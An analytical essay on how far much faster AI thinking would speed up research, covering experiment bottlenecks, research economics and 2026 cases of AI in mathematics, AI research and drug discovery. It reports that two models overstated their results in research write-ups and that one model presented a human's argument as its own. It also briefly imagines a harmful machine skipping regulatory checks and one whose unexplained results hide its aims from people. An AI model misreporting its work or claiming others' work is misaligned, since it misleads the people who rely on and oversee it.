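*Think Twice* (2013), a blog essay replying to Kelly, argues that a machine could run experiments faster, use less material, run more of them at once and choose more useful ones. Its main example is a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. The essay describes hypothetical warehouses full of such systems doing hundreds of millions of experiments in parallel.

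Running experiments in parallel saves time only when none of them depends on another's result. Even then, it doesn't shorten the longest experiment, because 1,536 dishes of cells take as long to grow as one.

Smaller experiments can be faster. The essay suggests dropping a grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall from the tower, which is about 56 metres high, takes 3.4 seconds without air resistance. A fall of a millionth of that height takes 3.4 thousandths of a second, so an experimenter could do a thousand of them in the same time. This lowers the 1 − p term by shortening each round, but only for processes whose speed depends on size. It wouldn't shorten an experiment that has to wait for cells to divide, because they don't divide faster in a smaller dish.

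Simulation moves work from the slow part of the formula to the fast part, because a faster computer can finish a simulation sooner. Kelly replied in 2017 that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out. That is true, but the omission is often harmless. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring nearly everything about the Moon except its motion. The difficulty is knowing what is safe to ignore, which scientists usually learn by comparing a model with reality. *Think Twice* agrees that models need physical checks, and adds that a machine could reuse each confirmed part at full speed. Kelly accepts that simulations help researchers pick the most promising paths. The disagreement is therefore about how many checks a model needs, and that number must be very different for an eclipse and a human liver.

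*Think Twice* also offers historical evidence that a lack of thinking often limits progress. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first well-documented flight with people aboard was in 1783. This is a good example because nobody had been waiting for the result of an experiment. Another example, the Second World War, is weaker. The essay credits those six years with radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, and guesses that innovation went three to four times faster than before. But Britain had working radar and Germany had flown a jet before the war began. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also spent most of its money on factories to produce uranium and plutonium, so its speed depended heavily on construction.

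### Amodei's estimate for biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, asks how much extra intelligence helps when something else is in short supply. He gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that can limit a very intelligent machine: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the complexity of some systems, constraints from people, and the laws of physics.

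Amodei is much more optimistic than Kelly but largely agrees with him about particle physics. Physicists already have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, so superintelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems, which limits how far ahead they can be predicted. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a million times more precisely extends a forecast by only 20 days. A faster computer without better measurements would extend it by less.

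Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI model working on biology, directing experiments as well as analysing data. The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He guesses that the copies would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, ten times the usual rate. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, and that ingenious researchers could find such tools ten times as often.

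His main example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes. He writes that the bacterial immune system behind it had been known since the 1980s, but that people took another 25 years to realise they could use it for editing. Biologists first noticed the system's odd repeated sequences in 1987, but no experiment showed that these protect bacteria against viruses until 2007. Researchers turned the system into a gene-editing tool about five years later. The example is less convincing given this history, because much of the delay came from finding out what the sequences did, though cleverer biologists might have thought of the decisive experiment sooner.

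Amdahl's law also casts doubt on the estimate. If the copies think 100 times faster than people, biology as a whole speeds up tenfold only if thinking takes 91 per cent of the time. In the drug timeline, thinking takes at most a third. Amodei's figure therefore also depends on reducing the time spent waiting, and he relies mostly on running many projects at once.

This explains why he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Suppose every new treatment needs at least four years of experiments, however clever its inventors. None would be ready in the first year, but if the machines began thousands of projects at once, a century's worth of treatments could arrive in the fifth. Running projects in parallel produces more treatments without removing the initial delay, so none would be ready in Harris's single week.

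### Which delays thinking could shorten

Thinking can speed up experiments least when they depend on how fast living things grow and age. Some bacteria can go through 500 generations in a week, while a single mouse pregnancy takes about three weeks. Biologists can save time by studying a faster-growing organism, but its biology may differ from ours in some important way.

Ageing is harder, because it may take decades to show that a drug lengthens human life. Amodei hopes for reliable biomarkers, early signs in the body that show how fast someone is ageing. A machine could look for them without waiting decades by using old records, such as those of the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed people in one American town since 1948. But a drug can improve a biomarker without helping the patient. Torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol as intended, but Pfizer abandoned it in 2006 because patients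 taking it died at a higher rate than those who weren't.

Thinking could do much to improve equipment. The Human Genome Project took 13 years to sequence most of a human genome, and a modern sequencer can do one in about a day. Better instruments shorten every later experiment that uses them, but someone has to build them first, and large ones take years. The governing council of CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the collider first circulated a beam in 2008. An intelligent machine could improve the design and schedule of such a project, or think of a smaller instrument to answer the same question with, but a large collider would still need a tunnel, magnets, and people or robots to install them.

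Human trials take a long time partly because most drugs work only slightly better than the alternative. A common rule of thumb is that each group in a trial needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation of outcomes. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, while a strong one with a d of 0.8 needs only 25. Amodei is therefore right that better drugs would go through trials faster. But trials also have to be large and long enough to detect side effects. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people. If the side effect takes two years to appear, the trial has to last at least that long.

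The COVID-19 vaccines show how much time people can save when they try. According to FDAnews (2021), the vaccines took an average of seven months from the start of trials to emergency authorisation. The median development time for vaccines approved in the previous five years was nine years and four months, 16 times as long. Amodei thinks even the mRNA vaccines, which took about nine months, could have been ready in about two.

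Very little of this gain came from faster thinking. Moderna settled its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genome. Companies then overlapped stages that they usually complete in sequence, and governments paid for doses in advance. The virus was also so common that enough trial volunteers soon caught it to show whether the vaccines worked, and emergency authorisation requires less evidence than full approval. A machine could recommend such measures for other diseases, but people would still have to pay for them and volunteer for the trials.

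Official review of a new drug takes much less time than its clinical development. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* examined 340 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. The median time in clinical development was 6.0 years for drugs in at least one FDA program to speed up development or review, and 7.2 years for the rest. Review added about a year. The programs may have saved less time than this difference suggests, because regulators reserve them for drugs that look especially useful. A machine could write a better application, but officials would still decide how long to spend reviewing it.

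Rules about trials and approval delay only those who obey them. Amodei assumes the machine would obey them, but one that wanted to harm people would have no reason to wait for a regulator or check for side effects. These delays therefore offer little protection in the case that worries Harris. Such a machine would still have to wait for cells to grow and equipment to arrive. In Yudkowsky's story, even people who think 60 billion times faster than the aliens need an alien to mix the contents of vials delivered by post.

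## What AI systems have done in mathematics, AI research and biology

If science is held back mostly by a shortage of thinking, AI should have its earliest and largest effects in fields that need no experiments. Mathematics needs only thinking and some way to check the result. AI research needs experiments, but they run on computers. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond. By late 2026, there were enough results in these fields to test the prediction.

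### Checking two very long proofs

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long, and other mathematicians took months to check it. Two months in, one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap, which Wiles spent a year closing.

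A computer can do the checking if somebody first rewrites the proof in a language such as Lean. The rewriting is laborious because Lean requires every step, including the ones human authors skip as obvious. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of Wiles's proof in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

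Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a human project with the same goal. *Formalizations in LEAN* (SPP 2026), a post on a mathematics blog, reports that he had a five-year grant and that the actual aim was only to reduce the theorem to major results from the 1980s. Five years is about 166 times as long as 11 days. The true ratio may be higher, because the 11 days covered the whole job, while the five years were planned for only part of it.

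But Claude depended on a lot of work that the 11 days don't include. The agents adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other, and built on Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics. They also had a published proof to follow. Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after the team moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which theorems depend on which, so that each agent can see what to prove next.

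Two months later, the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof that the list of them is complete runs to about 15,000 pages, written by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the proof in 24 days.

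A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) had called it "hopeless" to get people to do this, because the proof is so long. The best human comparison covers only the Feit–Thompson theorem, the first major step of the classification. A team led by Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research spent more than six years on a computer-checked proof of that theorem, as Knies reports in *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*. Six years is 91 times as long as the 24 days Axiom's agents took to do the entire classification.

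Feit and Thompson's original paper was 255 pages long. If Gonthier's team had formalized the rest of the classification at the same rate per page, the whole project would have taken them about 350 years, more than 5,000 times as long as it took Axiom. That figure greatly overstates the machines' advantage, because Gonthier's team had to build many of its tools and basic definitions from scratch. Axiom also needed people. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. If all of them had worked on all 24 days, their labour would have totalled about three working years.

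Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed correction, the most substantial in the Unbalanced Group Theorem. It also proved a new result in group theory in the process.

### How much of this was raw speed

Claude's Fermat run produced about six billion output tokens in 11 days, or roughly 6,300 a second. It would take 1,900 people talking nonstop to match that rate. If there were 60 agents, each averaged about 105 tokens a second, which is an ordinary speed for a commercial model. The high total came mostly from running many agents at once, and the calendar time fell by much less than a factor of 1,900.

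Claude's lead looks larger when measured in lines of Lean. Mathlib has 2.3 million lines and took nine years to write, according to a maintainer quoted in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. That is about 700 lines a day, while Claude wrote more than a million a day for the Fermat proof, about 1,700 times as many. But machine-written proofs contain a lot of padding. Five days after Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000 (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). If the Fermat proof could be shortened by the same factor as in the readable version, Claude's rate would fall to about 30 times Mathlib's.

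Estimates of how long a proof should take are also unreliable. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major theorem would take one to three weeks, and they finished it at about 9:40 that evening. They had expected another to take months and finished it within the 11 days.

Sometimes there is no sensible ratio of human time to AI time. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* describes a human project, begun in 2024, to check Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. An AI system called Gauss then finished the project in five days. Dividing two years by five days would ignore the work of the people, who had already drawn up a detailed plan and translated part of the proof.

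### Proving new theorems

Checking a known proof is closer to translation than to discovery, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a better test of what Harris's machine is supposed to do. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that a timeline Claude compiled spans 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November 2026.

Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on a different proof without AI for almost 12 years. Twelve years is about 107 times as long as 41 days. He released an incomplete draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, a blog post that reproduces a newspaper report, quotes Masullo as saying that the draft is not ready to submit. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps.

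The 41 days do not include Alpöge's preparation. He had been planning for this problem since he was a student, and he chose the approach. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared him to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The 41 days also do not include at least one failure. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that did not prove the hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Claude did raise the share of those points known to obey it from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent.

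| Work | Time with AI | Human comparison | Ratio | Human time at a million times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | 5 years planned, for part of the job | 166 | 2.6 minutes |
| Checking the classification of finite simple groups | 24 days | Over 6 years, for its first major step | 91 | 3.2 minutes |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | 41 days | Almost 12 years, unfinished | 107 | 6.3 minutes |

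The three ratios are so close partly by coincidence, because each compares different things. They all measure calendar time from the start of a successful project to a proof that a computer accepts. They don't measure how many hours people saved, what the computing cost or how long anyone will need to understand the result. A gain of around a hundredfold in calendar time is very large by the standards of any earlier research tool, but Harris's figure is about 10,000 times larger.

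The projects in the table are also all successes, and people rarely publish a timeline for a problem that a machine failed to solve. OpenAI's October 2026 release is useful because it comes with a count of attempts. *The Day Proofs Became Cheap* (therandomarchivist, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 research problems and got 372 families of results, or about one for every 11 problems. The average result took computing effort equivalent to three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a commercial product. The model left the other problems unsolved, and if those failures took as long as the successes, each success required about 32 hours in total, which is still very fast.

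Google's AlphaEvolve had a better success rate on problems where small improvements count. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems, and it improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Gómez-Serrano thinks an expert in the right area might have got any one of these results in a few months. At three months each, the 23 improvements would take an expert nearly six years. AlphaEvolve's advantage here was largely breadth, since no single expert knows all the areas.

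#### A shortage of mathematicians

One result supports the idea that a lack of thinkers had been holding mathematics back. Yang–Mills theory is the set of equations behind three of the four known forces of nature. Physicists have long relied on it, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically consistent without approximations. In the 1980s Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed techniques for proving this, and in September 2026 an OpenAI model used them to complete the proof. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that Balaban's programme had no obvious showstoppers, and that ten Balabans would have completed it by the 1990s.

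According to Witten, this problem needed only more thinking of the same quality. But he guesses that the second half of the problem, showing that the theory predicts no massless particles, is "pretty far off", because nobody has left similar handholds for it. His guess could be wrong, as many recent ones have been. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

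#### Two assumptions that turned out to be false

There was a comparable surprise in theoretical computer science, which also needs no experiments. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. The standard methods take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers and about *n*³ steps for a network of *n* points. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower the exponents 2 and 3, and had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are also hard.

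In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted both assumptions. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened it. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM exponent saves about 1 per cent of the steps for a list of a million numbers. To save half of them, the list would need about 10^376 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

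The discovery therefore matters for our understanding of computation, though it hardly helps make programs faster. It is also hard to express as a speed-up, because nobody knows how long people would have taken to refute assumptions that most of them believed.

### Asking AI to improve AI

AI research is a harder test than mathematics. Researchers can measure whether a new training method improves a model, but only by training models.

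In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI could do this kind of research by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method. It compared their results with those of a good method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

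A ratio of times would be meaningless here because neither model finished the job. Running the models faster would have produced the same weak methods sooner. They might have found better ones if they had used the extra time for more attempts, but each serious attempt would also have needed its own training run.

Two newer models already had information about the human method when Epoch AI tested them. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so the lack of a good idea can't have been the only obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also overstated their results in their write-ups. Lean would reject a proof that claimed too much, but a person has to spend time reading a research report closely to notice the same fault.

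*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, reports a test with a looser goal. AI agents worked on two research questions whose answers had not been published, so the agents could not have read them. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers behind the original projects judged the results and rejected both. Two questions are a very small sample, since agents that produced acceptable work half the time would still have both results rejected one time in four. The judges knew the questions well from their own work, but may have been attached to their own approach.

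People would probably have taken much longer to do the engineering that the agents did. In a field where engineering is most of the work, that alone could speed up research a good deal, provided a person with good judgement chooses what to build. This is roughly how Alpöge worked with Claude.

### A drug and a robotic laboratory

Rentosertib is one of the best-documented drugs designed with AI. Insilico Medicine developed it for a disease that scars the lungs, using AI both to pick the protein that the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The company reported taking about 18 months to get from choosing the protein to a candidate drug, about a third of the 4.5 years that the discovery stage usually takes.

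The later stages did not speed up in the same way. Insilico chose the candidate early in 2021 and began full trials in people about a year later, close to the normal time for preclinical testing. In June 2025 *Nature Medicine* published the results of a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost 20. Each group had only about 18 people, so a larger trial still has to confirm the benefit.

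The first published evidence that the drug may work therefore came more than four years after the end of the stage that AI shortened. If AI had found the molecule instantly, patients would have had that evidence 18 months sooner. The threefold gain is uncertain because it compares one company's showcase with an industry average. Similarly, AI screening for Mprosevir, the COVID-19 treatment, took days, while everything after it took years.

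Automating the laboratory reduces some of the waiting. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 chose mixtures of chemicals for making a protein outside living cells. Robots tested the mixtures, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next batch. Over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making the protein by 40 per cent.

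GPT-5 passed the previous best result after three rounds, which took about two months. Each round took around three weeks, but a model can plan a batch of experiments in hours at most, so thinking a million times faster would have saved very little of that time. The robots allowed each round to include thousands of mixtures, but the project still had only six chances to learn from earlier results.

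These cases involve professionals with good equipment. Novices gain even less. Hong and colleagues found that AI made no significant difference to their success in the laboratory.

### Why mathematics went first

AI sped up some mathematics projects around a hundredfold, the discovery stage of one drug threefold, and trials in people little or not at all. The speed argument predicts this order if thinking is scarce, but mathematics differs from biology in other ways that could produce the same order.

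Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check. A model can propose thousands of flawed arguments, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out, and mathematicians can still trust one that passes the check. Someone has to confirm that the code states the right theorem, but Lean can then check the proof automatically. Rubinstein's check of the compact Riemann proof included a run with six versions of Lean's core program, which accepted it after five hours. Biologists have to wait for a trial to get a comparably reliable answer about a drug.

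Yudkowsky regards this as a warning about AI research. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Epoch AI's test suggests that the price of each test also matters. A training method is testable, but a model can't try thousands of bad ones and discard them if each trial costs hundreds of dollars. This would matter less if small, cheap training runs reliably predicted the results of large ones.

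Ease of checking and freedom from experiments are hard to separate, because checking a proof is in effect an experiment that takes almost no time or effort. Philosophy could in principle separate them, since it needs no laboratory but has no equivalent of Lean for checking arguments. If thinking alone were the limit, AI should be transforming philosophy too. But philosophers don't agree on how to tell when a problem has been solved, so nobody could measure the speed-up.

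Mathematicians have also written nearly everything down. For the Fermat proof, Claude followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument, and Axiom's project drew on 715 papers and books. Even some new proofs rely heavily on old ones. According to Scientific American, a mathematician named Miller complained that an OpenAI proof about packing balls in 1,000 or more dimensions depends on an argument from his 2016 paper, and that the model presented the argument as its own. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, an important step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis.

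Abundant text can't fully explain the success, because people had the same papers and didn't find the proofs. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports Keating's first impression that the proof of the full hypothesis uses "completely different ingredients". But if the literature accounts for much of the success, a machine would slow down once it had used up the connections that people had missed. In laboratory sciences, it would also lack the tacit knowledge that scientists never wrote down.

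At the standard price of Claude Fable 5.2, the six billion output tokens of the Fermat run would cost $240,000, while a large drug trial often costs tens of millions. AI companies can therefore afford to try many famous problems, fail at most of them and announce only their successes. Proving a famous theorem is also good publicity, so it attracts effort that a question about liver enzymes would not.

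These explanations have different consequences for Harris's machine. If the main factor is how easily answers can be checked, faster thinking will transform biology only after somebody finds faster ways to test ideas about living things. If the main factors are cost and publicity, other sciences could catch up as soon as companies turn their attention to them. The evidence from rentosertib and the robotic laboratory favours the first explanation, because the developers of both had money and a strong interest in speed, and still spent most of the time on tests.

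### Whether a solved problem is the goal

Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

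Mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected its proof to require new ideas that would be useful elsewhere. For most of history nobody could verify a proof without following its reasoning, so someone nearly always understood a proof that was known to be correct. Lean can now verify a proof that nobody understands. Buzzard described the result as a "ridiculous, never seen before, situation" in which mathematicians know that the proof is correct but don't know what it is. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

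The measured speed-ups are too high if the goal is understanding. Suppose, for illustration, that mathematicians need two years to understand Claude's proof. Getting from the first idea to an understood proof would then take a little over two years, which is less than six times as fast as Masullo's 12 years. Understanding the proof is clearly slow work. Rubinstein produced a 265-page guide within two days with the help of several AI systems, but the guide still relies on thirteen unproved hypotheses, stated in classical terms, in place of parts of the Lean code.

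The same thing happened with Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI's model finished a written proof on 9 September, and the company finished the Lean version on 16 October, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). A committee of five physicists declared itself satisfied on 10 November, two months after the written proof. Its members checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but said they do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

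The medalists' objection is weaker against the speed argument, because machines can hold knowledge and other programs can immediately use a theorem proved in Lean. Buzzard judged Claude's Fermat proof robust enough to build on. A machine working for its own ends would not need to wait for people to understand its results, and the more it relied on results that nobody understood, the harder it would be for people to see where its work was heading.

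A machine might still need understanding of its own. Mathematicians use the term "theory building" for inventing concepts that make hard questions easier, as negative numbers made it possible to subtract three from two. A mind that only found ever longer proofs would eventually get stuck on problems that need a new concept. James Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of the Riemann proof is theory building and how much is skilful use of existing techniques. Sernau's shortened versions show that Claude can at least help remove unnecessary parts of a proof, and mathematicians now have 76,000 lines to search for a new idea instead of 17 million.

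## How models of research turn faster thinking into faster progress

Premise 4 of the speed argument, that knowledge grows in proportion to processing, is an extreme case of a model economists use to study research. In the general model, thinking and experiments combine into research effort, which raises the level of technology. Either step can turn a millionfold increase in thinking into a much smaller increase in progress.

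### Thinking and experiments

Let L be the amount of thinking and C the amount of experimentation, which in AI research is mostly computing. If the two have equal weight and both start at 1, research effort E is:

E = (½ L^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ C^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more thinking makes up for a shortage of experiments. When σ is 0, more thinking can't make up for the shortage at all, just as extra left shoes don't help someone who is short of right ones. σ would be high in a field where a good theorist can work out in advance what most experiments would show.

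Suppose C stays at 1 while L rises to a million:

- At σ = 0.5 the inner exponents are −1, so E is 1 / (½ × 0.000001 + ½), which is almost exactly 2.
- At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of L × C, so E is 1,000.
- At σ = 2 the inner exponents are ½, so E is (½ × 1,000 + ½)², or about 250,000.

Amdahl's law gives the same result as σ = 0.5 when thinking takes up half of a project's time. The gains also depend on the weights. If thinking had a weight of nine tenths, the three gains would be 10, 250,000 and 810,000. But whenever σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of thinking can raise.

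### Ideas that get harder to find

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that a steady rate of progress takes more and more researchers. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom's team found the same pattern in farming and medicine.

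Economists model research by assuming that the level of technology grows more slowly than the total effort people have put in so far. If the level grows as the cube root of total effort, multiplying the effort by a million multiplies the level by only 100.

Harder ideas slow down people as well as machines, so this doesn't by itself refute Harris. If people kept their research effort constant, they would still need 19,200 years to get as far as machines that put in a million times the effort for a week. But the world's research effort has been growing, at under 5 per cent a year according to MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and this growth has helped to keep technology advancing.

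If research effort has always grown by 4 per cent a year, all the research in history adds up to 25 years of work at today's rate. If every researcher in the world worked a million times faster for a week, they would add 19,200 years to that total, multiplying it by about 770. Without the speedup, effort growing by 4 per cent a year would take about 166 years to reach the same total. The same total gives the same level of technology, so the cube root doesn't affect this figure.

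| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in research effort | Work done in a week, at today's rate | Equivalent progress at the usual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 1 | 1,000 | 19 years | 14 years |
| 2 | 250,000 | 4,800 years | 132 years |
| No experiments needed | 1,000,000 | 19,200 years | 166 years |

So even in a science without experiments, Harris's 20,000 years of work would bring less than two centuries of progress at the usual pace, though that much progress in a week would still be overwhelming.

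### Copies that repeat one another's work

Extra researchers often duplicate their colleagues' work. Economists allow for this by counting N researchers as N^λ, where λ is usually between 0 and 1. A million copies of a machine would count as 1,000 researchers if λ is 0.5, and as 63 if λ is 0.3.

A single mind that runs a million times faster avoids this penalty. It finishes each idea before it starts the next, so it knows what it has already tried. A team whose members all speed up together faces no extra penalty, because they also hear about one another's results a million times sooner. This is another reason Harris's figure means much more as serial speed than as throughput.

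*AgentRxiv* (2025) describes an experiment in which "laboratories" of AI agents wrote papers on how to make a language model answer mathematics problems more accurately. One laboratory working alone wrote 40 papers and reached an accuracy of 78.2 per cent. Three laboratories working in parallel and sharing their papers wrote 120 and reached 79.8 per cent. They reached each level of accuracy sooner than the single laboratory, but at about three times the cost. Some of them may have tested the same ideas before they could read one another's results, and the last few points of accuracy may also be harder to gain. The comparison can't separate these two effects.

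Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks that even N^λ overstates how much adding researchers speeds up progress, because it implies that enough of them could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory, where no number of engineers could double productivity in the next ten minutes because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

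Some computations have the same property. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of cellular automata, grids in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. For some of these grids, nobody knows how to find the thousandth state much faster than by working through the first 999, even with extra computers.

Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the model, the technology for dividing up research and putting the results back together. This technology includes better simulators and ways of coordinating AI agents. If it improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual model still works. If it improves more slowly, an explosion of progress takes longer or never starts.

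New copies of an AI researcher can start with everything their colleagues know, without years of training. But copies tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### What AI companies' spending reveals

The elasticity of substitution has such a large effect on the answer that researchers have tried to measure it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their method is to see how companies respond when computing becomes cheaper relative to staff. If companies choose the cheapest mix of the two, then:

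computing per employee = constant × (wage / price of computing)^σ

The data give a σ of 2.58, which would make computing and thinking strong substitutes. If computing became half as expensive relative to staff, companies would use about six times as much of it per employee.

Whitfill and Wu then counted near-full-scale experiments instead of calculations, because researchers may have to test a new training method on a model nearly as large as the best ones, and those models keep growing. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

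The same spending can support both results, depending on how computing is measured. Suppose a calculation becomes ten times cheaper, but the largest models come to need 100 times as many calculations, so a full-scale experiment costs ten times more. Suppose also that companies spend a growing share of their budgets on computing. If we count calculations, companies are switching to the input that became cheaper, so computing and staff look like substitutes. But if we count full-scale experiments instead, companies are paying more for an input that became more expensive, presumably because staff can't replace it.

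The right count depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for such predictions but assume they don't improve over time. A machine that was very good at learning from small experiments would avoid much of the bottleneck.

The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how OpenAI divided its computing between research and training in 2024, so they applied the same ratio to every company and every year. This in effect assumes that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

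With equal weights, a millionfold increase in thinking multiplies research effort by about 320,000 if the elasticity is 2.58 and doesn't increase it at all if the elasticity is zero. The estimates therefore rule out very little. Even a precise estimate would be based on a decade of ordinary price changes, and the formula would have to hold far outside the range of those changes. Nobody has a comparable estimate for biology.

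### When better software runs more researchers

The discussion so far has assumed that the machine's speed stays fixed. AI research is different because it produces better AI. If a discovery lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, the larger group can look for the next discovery.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reviews the evidence on this feedback. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one company's chips could support the equivalent of at least two million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

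Whether progress then accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each round of research improves the software enough to make the next round faster, and fades if r is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already argued that r could be above 1.

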